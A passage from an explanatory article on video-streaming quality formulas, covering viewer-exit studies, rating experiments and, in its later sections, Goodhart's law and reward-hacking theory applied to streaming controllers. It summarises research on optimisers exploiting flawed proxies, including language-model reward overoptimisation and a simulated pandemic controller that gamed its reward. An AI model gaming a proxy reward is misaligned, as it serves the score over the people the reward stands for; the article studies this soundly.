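Other differences may exaggerate the effect. "Cable" covers both fast and slow lines, and the viewers who had stalls were probably more often on the slow ones. They would then also tend to get a lower bitrate and more switching, and Krishnan and Sitaraman didn't match viewers on either. Some of the 5% may therefore be due to bitrate and switching, the other terms of the formula, rather than to stalls. Krishnan and Sitaraman acknowledge that unmeasured factors such as age could matter, and they present their results as strengthening a causal conclusion without proving it. Stalls still seem likely to make people leave, because two people at the same point in the same video differ in far fewer ways than two people picked from the logs at random.

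### Waiting for the first picture

Krishnan and Sitaraman also measured how long people wait for a video to start. If a video starts after three seconds, we cannot know whether that viewer would have waited for five. For each delay $x$, they therefore counted only the people who had given up before $x$ seconds and those who had waited at least that long:

$$\text{abandonment rate}(x) = \frac{\text{gave up before } x}{\text{gave up before } x + \text{waited at least } x}$$

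The share of viewers who give up waiting for a video is close to zero for the first two seconds and then climbs by about 5.8 percentage points for each further second. The study estimated this increase by fitting a line to the early part of the curve, and used matched pairs separately to compare which viewers give up sooner. Viewers waiting for a video of under 30 minutes gave up first more often than those waiting for a longer one, by a margin of 11.5% of pairs. Between fibre and mobile connections the margin was 38.25%, so the fibre viewer gave up first in roughly 69 pairs out of 100.

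Confounding can make an effect look too small. Mobile viewers are more patient with startup delay, and their connections are probably slower to start. If so, the longest delays fall mostly on the people who mind them least, and pooling all viewers makes delay look less harmful than it is for a given viewer.

Yin and colleagues gave a second of start-up delay the same weight as a second of stalling. Data on viewers who wait for the video to start suggest that start-up delay should count for less. Dobrian and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the play time of individual views of long on-demand videos. *Should I stay or should I go* (2019), a study of YouTube viewing, found that stalls affected the share of a video that people watched more than start-up delay did. The correlation was much stronger, at −0.74, when Dobrian and colleagues compared average start-up delay on a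 long-video service with total viewing over a week. Slow starts may discourage people from coming back, or people with slow connections may use streaming less.

The only matched-pair evidence on return visits concerns videos that failed to play. Krishnan and Sitaraman paired people who left a site after such a failure with people whose visits were normal. Heavy users are more likely to encounter a failure at some point, so the people in each pair also had to have the same number of earlier visits and nearly the same earlier viewing time. Among 458,621 pairs, those in which only the person with the normal visit returned within a day outnumbered those in which only the other person did by 10,999, or about 2.4% of all pairs. Within a week the margin was 2.32%. Quality formulas have no term for a video that never plays, and Krishnan and Sitaraman did not test whether stalls keep people from returning.

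### Stalls in more recent services

In roughly 100,000 Kuaishou log entries with stalls, people kept watching about four times as often as they left. Jia and colleagues found that viewers left much more often after several stalls than after one, and less often if they had already watched for more than 20 seconds. Viewers also tolerated less stalling when watching in full HD. A formula that multiplies total stall time by a single weight can't represent any of these patterns.

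Viewers also differed widely in how much stalling they tolerated. Among active users, about a fifth tolerated almost none, another fifth tolerated more than five seconds, and a tenth tolerated more than ten. Yet most exits have little to do with bitrate, stalls or switching. When Jia and colleagues trained a neural network to predict exits from all the data, only about 20% of the exits it predicted happened. When trained only on cases with stalls, the network scored above 95% on every measure they reported.

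The timing of a stall may also matter, but the YouTube evidence is hard to interpret. Among viewers who had a lot of stalling and watched at least a fifth of the video, the average share watched was 67% when the stalls came early and 52% when they came late. This contradicts anecdotal evidence, mentioned by Dobrian and colleagues, that early interruptions annoy people most. But the comparison leaves out anyone who quit before a fifth of the video because of an early stall, and many of the early stalls were really start-up delays.

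In *SILC* (2026), 44 TikTok users rated two sessions from 1 to 7 for engagement and network quality. They reported lower engagement when the network seemed worse, but because they gave both ratings themselves, a dull session could have lowered both.

*DeLoad* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence from a week-long live test on Douyin. Short-video apps download the beginnings of upcoming videos before the viewer swipes to them, and the test compared several ways of deciding how much to fetch in each request. The variant that fetched one second at a time used the connection inefficiently, and it had the most stalling and the lowest watch time of the four new variants. Because the service assigned viewers to variants, poor connections cannot easily explain the difference.

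Average stall time did not fully explain watch time, though. A variant with five-second requests had slightly less stalling than the full system but also less watch time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the full system did better because it gave smoother playback to people with cheap phones, who tend to have the worst connections. The full system raised watch time by 0.9 per thousand over the platform's existing method, according to the results section (the abstract has 0.9%, ten times as much). In simulation, the same system had beaten its rivals by 34 to 87% on a formula combining bitrate, stalls and wasted data. The simulated gains were much larger, but they are not directly comparable with the live result because the rivals in the simulation were different from the live baseline.

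### What is a second of stalling worth?

To set a formula's weights from viewers' behaviour, a designer would need to know the effect of each term with the others held constant. The evidence comes closest to this for stalling, where matched pairs and the Douyin test gave results in the same direction. Start-up delay is convincingly linked to people giving up before the video begins, but that link rests on a regression. None of these studies isolated the effect of switching, and the only direct evidence on it is the ambiguous pattern of exits in the Kuaishou logs. The causal evidence for picture quality is no better, since Krishnan and Sitaraman did not test bitrate and the five-day trial at Kuaishou barely changed video quality.

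No study here reliably shows how to weigh stalls against bitrate, but the Kuaishou logs allow a rough guess, which puts the stall weight far above the usual values. In Pensieve's linear formula, a second of stalling lowers the score about as much as dropping one chunk from the highest bitrate to the lowest. At Kuaishou, the difference in exit rate was about a hundred times as large for stalls as for picture quality, so one stall was associated with as much leaving as about a hundred chunks of poor picture. Even if the typical stall lasted five seconds, the implied weight per second would be about twenty times Pensieve's 4.3.

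It would be a mistake to put that number into a controller. Confounding may inflate the apparent effect of stalls, and exits measure only one kind of reaction. A blurred picture can spoil a video for someone who still watches to the end, whereas a stall gives the viewer an obvious moment to leave. The Kuaishou figures also describe short videos, where viewers can easily swipe to the next one.

A proper estimate would need a trial that varied bitrate and stalling separately. Randomly assigning viewers to different controllers does not do this, because changing the controller usually changes bitrate, stalls and switching together. Capping the bitrate for a random group of viewers would be easy. Deliberately giving another group more stalls would be harder, although one group of Douyin's users did get more stalling than the others for a week, as a side effect of testing a download method.

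## How well do the formulas predict viewers' ratings?

To test a formula, researchers have volunteers watch and grade prepared sessions, then check whether the formula's scores rise and fall with the grades. The sessions can include deliberate stalls, which a streaming service would hesitate to impose on its viewers. Peroni and Gorinsky (2024) point out in *Quality of Experience in Video Streaming* that Yin and colleagues never ran such a test on their formula, but other researchers have since tested it.

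### How a rating experiment works

Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected SQoE-IV, a widely used set of ratings, at the University of Waterloo and described it in *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming*. They took 32-second clips from five videos (slides, a video game, an animated film, nature and sport) and compressed each clip in two formats, at 13 bitrates from 235 to 16,800 kbps. Five controllers then streamed every clip over nine recordings of real network speeds, with separate sessions for phones, monitors and televisions. This made 1,350 sessions (5 videos × 2 formats × 9 recordings × 5 controllers × 3 devices). The researchers rebuilt each session as an ordinary video file, stalls included, so that every rater would see the same thing. They cut out the start-up delay and the first chunk, so SQoE-IV contains no evidence about waiting for the first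 picture.

Ninety-seven people took part, each on one device, so about 32 people rated each session and the database holds about 43,000 ratings. Each person watched 450 sessions, which took about five and a half hours over three days, and rated each session overall on a 100-point scale. Volunteers in a pilot study had lost interest and paid attention only to the first few chunks, so participants in the main study also had to press a key at every stall. Duanmu and colleagues discarded ratings for sessions in which the person missed a stall, and excluded five people entirely. They then adjusted for differences in how people used the scale and averaged the ratings for each session to get its mean opinion score.

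Many studies use five grades, from bad to excellent, instead of 100 points. Peroni and Gorinsky recommend five grades because raters hardly use the finer scale. Among the SQoE-IV ratings made on monitors, 6.4% are exactly 50, and most of the other popular scores are also multiples of five.

Researchers usually judge a formula by how well its scores correlate with the mean opinion scores. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the formula puts the sessions in the same order as the ratings do, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Duanmu and colleagues tested eleven models on SQoE-IV after refitting the weights of nearly all of them to two older sets of ratings, so a poor result reflects the formula's structure more than its published weights. Yin and colleagues' sum had a rank correlation of 0.54. A similar sum with the logarithm of bitrate reached 0.66, and one with a computed measure of picture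 quality reached 0.69.

The wide bitrate ladder probably explains much of this gap. The linear formula gives a chunk at 16,800 kbps almost four times as many points as one at 4,300 kbps, but few people would see a fourfold improvement. *A Knowledge-Driven Quality-of-Experience Model for Adaptive Streaming Videos* (Duanmu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same linear sum reached a correlation of 0.74 on an earlier database, SQoE-III. A single correlation is therefore of little use for judging a formula unless we know which sessions people rated.

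A formula can also correlate well with viewers' ratings largely by separating very good sessions from very bad ones, while still making mistakes in close comparisons. *Dynamic Resolution Switching for Live Streaming* (2026), from Amazon Prime Video, says that picture-quality measures tuned for overall correlation with ratings often misjudge the point at which a higher resolution starts to look better than a lower one. Prime Video's team trained its own measure on direct comparisons between two versions.

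### Which of two sessions did the viewer prefer?

*Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also tested the formulas on comparisons. It counted how often each formula put two SQoE-IV sessions in the same order as a person who had rated both.

Huang and colleagues included the formulas of MPC and Pensieve in their test, along with one from the research project Puffer and one from Comyco, a controller that learns by imitation. P.1203 is an ITU standard that predicts ratings with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. KSQI is the model from Duanmu and colleagues' 2019 paper. Huang and colleagues added a linear formula and a neural network, both trained on pairs from the same database. They also tested the mean opinion score itself, as if a formula had predicted it perfectly.

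| Source of the order | Measure of picture quality | Same order as the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| MPC's formula (Yin and colleagues) | Bitrate | 61.21% |
| Pensieve's formula | Bitrate | 61.25% |
| Puffer's formula | SSIM | 62.59% |
| P.1203 | Bitrate and resolution | 64.86% |
| KSQI | VMAF | 66.70% |
| Comyco's formula | VMAF | 66.95% |
| Huang and colleagues' linear formula | VMAF | 67.26% |
| True mean opinion score | None | 72.15% |
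| Huang and colleagues' neural network | VMAF and bitrate | 75.47% |

When a viewer gave two sessions different scores, random guessing would rank them correctly half the time. When the viewer gave them the same score, a formula counts as right if its two scores differ by less than 5%, which random numbers rarely do. Guessing would therefore get a little under 50% of all pairs right.

The tie rule matters more when ties are common. Peroni and Gorinsky report that round numbers are popular, which implies that at least 1.7% of pairs are ties. The share is probably higher, since each rater is likely to have personal favourites. The rule is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a formula's scores shrinks the relative gaps between them, so more pairs count as ties even though the order stays the same. Differences of a few tenths of a point between rows may come from this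 rule alone.

No formula that gives each session a single score could agree with every viewer, so it is fairer to compare the formulas with the mean opinion score than with perfect agreement. MPC's and Pensieve's formulas, at 61% agreement, are closer to guessing than to perfect agreement, but they cover about half the distance from guessing to the mean opinion score's level of agreement. The best linear formula covers nearly four-fifths of it. P.1203 might do better on longer sessions, because its developers designed it for sessions of at least a minute and these sessions last about half a minute.

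### Why the true average reaches only 72%

The SQoE-IV raters disagreed a lot, and when two people disagree about which session was better, any single ranking is wrong for one of them. Huang and colleagues found that the highest and lowest ratings were more than 50 points apart for almost every session, and some sessions drew scores from 0 to 100. These gaps exaggerate the typical disagreement because they depend on the two most extreme of about 32 raters. Duanmu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 17 points. If that is the spread within a session, the highest and lowest ratings would normally be about 70 points apart, even though most raters were within 17 points of the average.

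Individual raters' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the mean opinion scores. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, this means a rater's scores and the mean opinion scores put about 74% of pairs in the same order, close to the 72% that Huang and colleagues found.

Some of the disagreement arises because raters use the scale differently. One rater almost never went below 60, while others gave scores as low as 0. The pairwise test only compares scores from the same person, so these differences cannot affect it, and the remaining disagreement must come from preferences and noise. Duanmu and colleagues describe one rater who was 40% more sensitive to picture quality and another who was 50% more sensitive to stalls. About nine in ten raters preferred a picture that sometimes improved, and the rest preferred one that stayed poor throughout.

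Fitting a separate model to each viewer improves predictions, which suggests that many of these differences are consistent. *Empowerment of Atypical Viewers via Low-Effort Personalized Modeling of Video Streaming Quality* (2023) collected 14,400 ratings from 120 people online. With about 22 minutes of ratings from a viewer, a personal model was on average at least 42% more accurate than the best of ten general models, and at least 85% more accurate for people with unusual tastes. Some of the gain may come from learning how each person uses the rating scale.

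Average ratings are stable. In *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2018) had 65 people rate 420 sessions. They split each session's ratings into two groups and found a correlation of 0.96 between the groups. A formula also looks more accurate when compared with average ratings than with individual ones. Duanmu and colleagues' results imply that Yin and colleagues' formula orders about 69% of SQoE-IV pairs as the mean opinion scores do, compared with 61% for individual viewers.

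A neural network that knows nothing about the individual rater can beat the true average at predicting which of two sessions a rater prefers. Suppose two people rate session A at 60 and session B at 50, while a third rates A at 10 and B at 90. The mean opinion score is 43 for A and 63 for B, so it ranks B first, although two of the three raters preferred A. A model trained on pairs learns to predict the majority's preference, so it ranks A first.

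Huang and colleagues conclude that mean opinion scores fail to capture viewers' experience accurately. The example partly supports this, but the pairwise test counts a 10-point preference the same as an 80-point one, and it is not obvious that a service should do the same. The network's margin over the formulas may also be overstated. The sizes of the training and test sets suggest that Huang and colleagues split the pairs at random, rather than the sessions, so the network had probably seen most of the test sessions during training.

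### What raters notice and the formula leaves out

In *SENSEI*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2021) tested whether the timing of a stall matters by asking online workers to rate versions of a 25-second football clip, each with a single one-second stall at a different point. A stall during the goal lowered the average rating 2.1 times as much as a stall five seconds earlier.

They repeated the test on 16 videos with three kinds of fault: a one-second stall, a four-second stall and a four-second drop in bitrate. In 21 of the 48 combinations of video and fault, a fault at the worst moment lowered the rating at least about twice as much as the same fault at the best moment. The moments ranked in almost the same order for all three faults, with rank correlations of about 0.95. Random variation in the ratings could make some moments look worse than others, but it would not make the same moments look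 worst each time.

Sensitivity therefore seems to depend on what is happening in the video. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention when tension builds or a scoreboard appears, and less during scenic transitions. Software that detects motion or highlights could not find the sensitive moments, so the researchers paid people to rate each video separately, at about $31 per minute of footage. *Online Profiling and Adaptation of Quality Sensitivity for Internet Video* points out that rating studies done in advance cannot find these moments in a new episode or a live match.

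Memory also matters, since people give their rating at the end. Bampis and colleagues had raters move a slider throughout each clip and then give an overall score. The overall score had a correlation of 0.58 with the slider's position four to five seconds in, and 0.94 with its position 20 seconds later. This difference probably overstates the effect of memory, because a slider near the end of the clip may already reflect the person's opinion of the whole session. Duanmu and colleagues' 2020 study compared sessions with similar average picture quality in which either the first or the last chunk was poor. Only about 60% of raters minded the poor ending more.

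The harm from a stall also does not grow steadily with its length. In SQoE-IV, ratings fell less steeply once stalls lasted more than about two seconds, then more steeply again after six. Bampis and colleagues saw signs that raters became less sensitive to extra stalling after about four seconds. Earlier studies that Duanmu and colleagues reviewed in 2019 found that several short stalls are worse than one long stall of the same total length. Stalls also did more harm on phones than on monitors or televisions, and more in videos with a lot of motion and a continuous story.

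The smoothness penalty treats rises and falls in quality alike, but the studies in the 2019 review found that a fall lowers the rating by more than a rise of the same size improves it. Let $U$ and $D$ again be the sums of all rises and all falls. If each unit of rise adds $a$ points and each unit of fall subtracts $b$, with $b > a > 0$, the total is

$$aU - bD = -(b-a)D + a\left[q(R_K) - q(R_1)\right]$$

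The last term adds points when the session ends with a better picture than it began with, which fits the evidence that people remember endings. The usual smoothness penalty contains the same term with a minus sign, so it subtracts points for a better ending. The term involves only the first and last chunks, so it matters in a 30-second clip but very little in a film.

KSQI builds several of these findings into its scoring. It replaces fixed weights with a table of penalties for every combination of stall length and picture quality just before the stall, and a similar table for changes in quality. Duanmu and colleagues fitted the tables to ratings, with rules to keep the penalties plausible. For example, a longer stall can't have a smaller penalty than a shorter one, and splitting a stall in two can't reduce the total penalty.

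These rules improve the predictions less than a better measure of picture quality does. Across four databases, KSQI's scores had an average linear correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and removing all the rules lowered it to 0.72. Using bitrate instead of VMAF lowered it to 0.65, but using the logarithm of bitrate lowered it only to 0.74. Taking the logarithm of bitrate, as one of Pensieve's three formulas does, therefore gives most of VMAF's benefit over plain bitrate. The best measure still depends on the video. In SQoE-IV, sport looked poor at low bitrates and good at 7 Mbps, while nature scenes looked decent at low bitrates and improved little at higher ones.

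Even formulas fitted to the same ratings can give different controllers the highest score. Peroni and Gorinsky fitted eight models to 70% of the SQoE-IV sessions, added P.1203 and a neural network as published, and used all ten to compare four controllers on the remaining sessions. A simple rate-based controller scored highest under five models, a buffer-based one under four and MPC under one. Under nine of the ten models, the top controller led by less than 4%.

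### How much a panel resembles an audience

The main advantage of a rating study is that the researcher decides what each person sees. A poor home connection cannot explain a low rating, as it might explain an early exit in a service's logs. How well a study can isolate the effect of one term in the formula depends on how the researcher made the sessions. Zhang and colleagues moved one stall and kept everything else the same, so the timing must have caused the difference in ratings. The SQoE-IV sessions came from running real controllers on recordings of real networks, so low bitrates, stalls and quality changes still tend to occur together, and it is harder to tell which of them people disliked.

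Sessions that are more artificial separate the faults better but can be unrealistic. In a set of simulated sessions that Peroni and Gorinsky examined, most stalls lasted under half a second and few lasted more than two seconds. A study that picks stall lengths evenly between zero and five seconds therefore shows people far more long stalls than they would normally see. It may also overstate the formulas' accuracy, since sessions with very bad stalls are easy to rank.

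The raters watched under unusual conditions. Each SQoE-IV rater watched the same five clips 90 times, so by the end they must have known what would happen next. Having to press a key at every stall may also have made the stalls more noticeable. *GameScope* (2026), a study of game videos that aimed for at least 30 online ratings per clip, told raters to judge technical quality and not how appealing the video looked. This suits comparisons of compression methods, but it deliberately excludes the viewer's interest in the content.

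Most of these clips last about half a minute, so a two-second stall takes up around 7% of the session. Weights fitted to ratings of these clips may not suit a film, where the same stall is a tiny fraction of the viewing time and the viewer may have forgotten it by the end. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) used longer sessions, of up to six minutes, with 71 participants. But its sessions came from only two recordings of mobile network speed, and six minutes is still much shorter than a television episode.

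## Why can a formula that predicts satisfaction fail once it is maximised?

Researchers check a formula against viewer ratings of sessions that the researchers designed or that existing controllers produced. A controller that maximises the formula produces different sessions, chosen because they score highly. If the formula overrates some kind of session, that kind will appear more often than it did in the data used for the check.

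The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways for a proxy to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and each has a counterpart in streaming.

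The simplest reason is selection on noise, known as regressional Goodhart. Every imperfect measure contains some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick an error in its favour. Data from Puffer, a Stanford website that streams live television and assigns sessions to controllers at random, show how large this noise can be. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports that even with 1.75 years of video per controller, the margin of error on each stall ratio was 10 to 17%. If a service tested ten identical controllers with that much data and kept the best, the winner would typically appear to stall 8 to 13% less than average, but the advantage would vanish in the next test.

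In the extremal form, maximisation leads to sessions unlike any in the original data. In a hypothetical session, playing Pensieve's 48-chunk clip at 4.3 instead of 1.85 Mbps adds 118 points under the linear formula, enough to offset a single 27-second freeze. That freeze is nearly as long as a whole clip in SQoE-IV, so its ratings are poor evidence that viewers would accept the trade.

Causal failures occur when the proxy and the outcome are correlated but neither causes the other. In Dobrian and colleagues' logs, low frame rates were correlated with longer viewing of live sport, probably because some videos were playing in hidden windows, so a service that cut everyone's frame rate would gain nothing. The smoothness penalty may have the same flaw if quality changes are mostly a symptom of a bad connection.

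The adversarial form needs another agent with its own goals. For example, an encoder company whose customers compare products by VMAF could sharpen its pictures to inflate its scores. A trained controller has no goal apart from its reward, so its case is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise predicts no adversarial effects in its experiments with language models, because the models were too weak for such strategies.

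### How much damage can noise do?

Suppose that scores and outcomes across many candidate policies follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, the expected outcome $G$ of a policy with score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M = m] = 0.6\,m$$

A policy that scores 2 standard deviations above the mean will therefore have an outcome 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, on average. This is lower than its score, but the policy is still a good choice, and one with a score of 3 would do better, averaging 1.8. Individual outcomes vary around these averages with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, so about one in 15 policies with a score of 2 has a worse outcome than the average policy.

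*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here is to multiply the score by 0.6. This removes the forecast's bias but does not make the score any more useful for finding good policies.

The score also becomes less informative near the top. Among policies that score above 2, its correlation with the outcome is only about 0.25, which may be why formulas are so poor at telling good controllers apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the expected outcome keeps rising even as the correlation goes to zero. They show that it remains benign when the error is correlated with the outcome, as long as the outcome varies more than the error.

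The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The very highest scores are then mostly due to error. In an invented example with a similar effect, one policy in a thousand exploits a flaw that gives it a score of 5, although its outcome is average. The rest follow the normal distribution above.

| Policies kept | Average outcome without the flaw | Average outcome with the flaw |
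|---|---|---|
| Score above 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Score above 2 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Score above 3 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| Score above 4 | 2.54 | 0.08 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but making it stricter still removes nearly all the gain. The flaw lowers the overall correlation only from 0.60 to 0.59, so a check on a few hundred policies would probably miss it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version for errors that are independent of the outcome. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the outcome's, the expected outcome of the selected policies returns to the average across all policies as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the outcome has no upper limit, the expected outcome grows without limit. A bounded reward prevents the first case, and streaming formulas are bounded above because a chunk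 can earn no more than the top version's points and the other terms only subtract. But the loss in the table occurs even though no flawed policy there scores more than 5.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rough limit on selection when errors have a power-law tail, one kind of heavy tail. At a correlation of $\rho$, keeping less than a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ of the candidates can be counterproductive. That fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9. At 0.77, KSQI's average correlation with ratings, it is 83%, so one could safely discard only the worst sixth. This limit would be severe, but it applies to streaming only if the formulas' errors have such tails.

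Maximising a formula can even make the outcome worse than average if the formula's largest errors coincide with the worst outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected outcome falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simpler example in which optimising a reward that looks predictive during training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

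### When is a proxy impossible to exploit?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders under them. Writing $J_1$ for a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2$ for its total under the proxy, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

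A formula that counts stall seconds but not the number of stalls is easy to exploit in this way. The 1,800 kbps connection, for example, is slightly too slow for the 1,850 kbps version. Once the buffer is down to one four-second chunk, a controller that stays at 1,850 kbps stalls for 0.11 seconds on every chunk, or 15 times per minute of video. Each chunk earns $1.85 - 4.3 \times 0.11 = 1.37$ points under the linear formula. A controller that stays at 1,200 kbps never stalls but earns only 1.2. The formula therefore ranks the two controllers in the wrong order if each interruption bothers the viewer by more than 0.17 points beyond the penalty for its length, which is what the formula subtracts for 0.04 seconds of stalling.

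A larger stall weight would correct the ranking of this pair, but other pairs would still be ranked wrongly. For example, seven half-second freezes score better than one four-second freeze at any weight, because their total is half a second shorter.

Skalse and colleagues proved that no choice of weights can fix every pair when the set of policies is rich enough. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits counting less). Slight changes to the probabilities of a policy that chooses at random can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. So if the set contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all slight variations of its probabilities, two rewards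 can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

Limiting the set to policies that score close to the best possible does not help, because that set also contains an open set. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, so applying it to a video player requires rounding the buffer level and download speeds first.

With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Neither version implies that a particular formula is safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but one that counts only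 the attic scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Omissions are harmless if everything omitted, taken together, matters no more than the smallest difference the proxy counts. Stall time fails this test badly, because the formula counts differences of hundredths of a second, and an interruption surely matters more than that.

A hackable formula can still lead to good behaviour. On the same 1,800 kbps connection, a single chunk at 1,200 kbps refills the buffer enough for the next 12 chunks to play at 1,850 kbps without stalling. Even after the penalty for two quality changes, this pattern averages 1.70 points per chunk, more than either of the other controllers. A controller that maximised the linear formula would therefore avoid the constant small stalls. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict,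 since it counts pairs of policies that training may never reach.

### What happens to things the formula leaves out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by several attributes, all of which a person wants more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

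This need not leave the person worse off, but a second theorem gives conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level. Loosely, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must have room to fall far enough.

In streaming, the limited resource is the connection, and the omitted attribute could be freedom from interruptions. The theorem fits this case poorly because there can be at most one stall per chunk, which limits the harm, and because the formula does penalise the time that stalls take. On the 1,800 kbps connection, one extra second of downloading can raise the bitrate of a four-second chunk by 0.45 Mbps. The linear formula adds 0.45 points for the sharper picture and subtracts 4.3 for the one-second stall.

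Data use is a better example because Pensieve's formulas have no term for it. Using less data lowers picture quality and therefore the score, so a controller that maximises the score will use as much data as the connection and the bitrate ladder allow. That may be more than a viewer on a metered mobile plan wants to use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the losses disappear if the optimiser has to keep the omitted attributes at their starting levels. This is practical for interruptions because players log every stall, so a service could reject any new controller that interrupts viewers more often than the current one.

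### A correlation that belongs to the old controller

Requiring a proxy to agree with the true reward on every pair of policies excludes nearly all useful proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the two correlate in the situations that some base policy encounters. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In streaming, the base policy would be the controller that produced the logged sessions.

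They proved a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, $\Delta_R$, for any policy that stays within situations the base policy sometimes encounters:

$$\frac{\Delta_R}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_P$ is the improvement in the proxy, the two $\sigma$ are standard deviations under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation. $\chi^2$ measures how much the situations the new policy encounters differ from those under the base policy. With $r = 0.6$ and a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations, the guarantee disappears when $\chi^2$ reaches 6.25. The situations the new policy encounters are then, on average, 7.25 times as common as they were under the base policy.

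Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing. In all five, maximising the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while adding a penalty based on $\chi^2$ gave a higher one. None of the tasks involved streaming, but the insulin task is closely analogous. Giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, and choosing a slightly higher bitrate for each chunk can drain a buffer in the same way. Limiting how far a new controller's buffer levels depart from the old controller's is therefore safer than limiting how often its choices differ.

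*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has the known correlation with the proxy. Its policies did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Can a choice of six bitrates do much harm?

One could argue that a flawed reward should do little harm in a video player, because this theory is about agents with far more freedom. Pensieve can only choose among six versions of the next chunk. It cannot sharpen the picture, alter the logs or do anything else its designers did not foresee.

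Some evidence suggests that a flawed proxy does less harm when its optimiser is less capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a very capable optimiser of an underspecified proxy does serious damage, but some such proxies improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that restricting a self-driving car in a traffic simulator to coarser steps of acceleration raised the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

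Their pandemic simulator is a counterexample. The controller could only tighten restrictions, loosen them or leave them alone. Its proxy reward omitted political cost, which the true reward included. A larger neural network learned to impose restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but lowered the true reward. A few actions, repeated many times, allow a great variety of behaviour. In streaming, six versions of each of 48 chunks make about $2 \times 10^{37}$ possible sessions, although most of them differ in ways nobody would notice.

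A short calculation tests the reply for streaming itself. Let a formula add $w$ points per Mbps and subtract $\mu$ points per second of stall. When the buffer has run down, raising the bitrate by 1 Mbps lengthens the stall by $L/C$ seconds, where $L$ is the chunk length and $C$ the connection speed in Mbps. The higher bitrate therefore always scores better, however long the stalls become, if

$$C > \frac{\mu L}{w}$$

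Pensieve's linear formula rewards raising the bitrate despite the resulting stalls only when the connection is faster than $4.3 \times 4 = 17.2$ Mbps. A connection that fast can carry the top version without stalling, so the flaw never matters. In Alt and colleagues' first setting, which uses two-second chunks and weights of 6 for quality and 2 for stalls, the threshold is only 0.67 Mbps, assuming bitrates in Mbps and stalls in seconds. On a 1 Mbps connection, a 3.5 Mbps chunk takes seven seconds to arrive, stalls playback for five and scores $21 - 10 = 11$ points, while a 1 Mbps chunk causes no stall and scores 6. A controller that maximised this score would freeze the picture for five of every seven seconds.

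The small action space rules out exotic failures, but it still allows a nearly unwatchable session. Pensieve's formula avoids such a session because of its weights, and worse weights would lead to one even with the same bitrate ladder.

### Three causes of a disappointing controller

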